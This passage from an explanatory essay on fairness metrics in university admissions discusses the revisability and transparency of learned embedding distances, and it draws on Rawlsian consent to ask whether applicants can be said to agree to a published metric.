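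An embedding is also harder to revise predictably. Adding Ida and Jonas to the comparable pairs and refitting the matrix could change the distances between many other applicants. The university could limit this problem by publishing a fixed set of test pairs and reporting how each revision affects them. It could also publish the comparable examples and the arbiters' answers, which contain much of the policy judgement. People can read and dispute these even when they can't interpret the matrix.

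Publishing a metric doesn't mean that the people it applies to have consented to it. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, connects the public metric with John Rawls's idea that rules are fair if people agree to them in advance, knowing that the same rules will apply to everyone. A panel of crowdworkers or former jurors can't agree on applicants' behalf. The regulator envisioned in the 2011 framework could use a learned distance as a first draft, publish it with the examples behind it and rule on objections like Jonas's. It would then have to decide whether 100 points is the right correction for a poor school and defend that decision in public.
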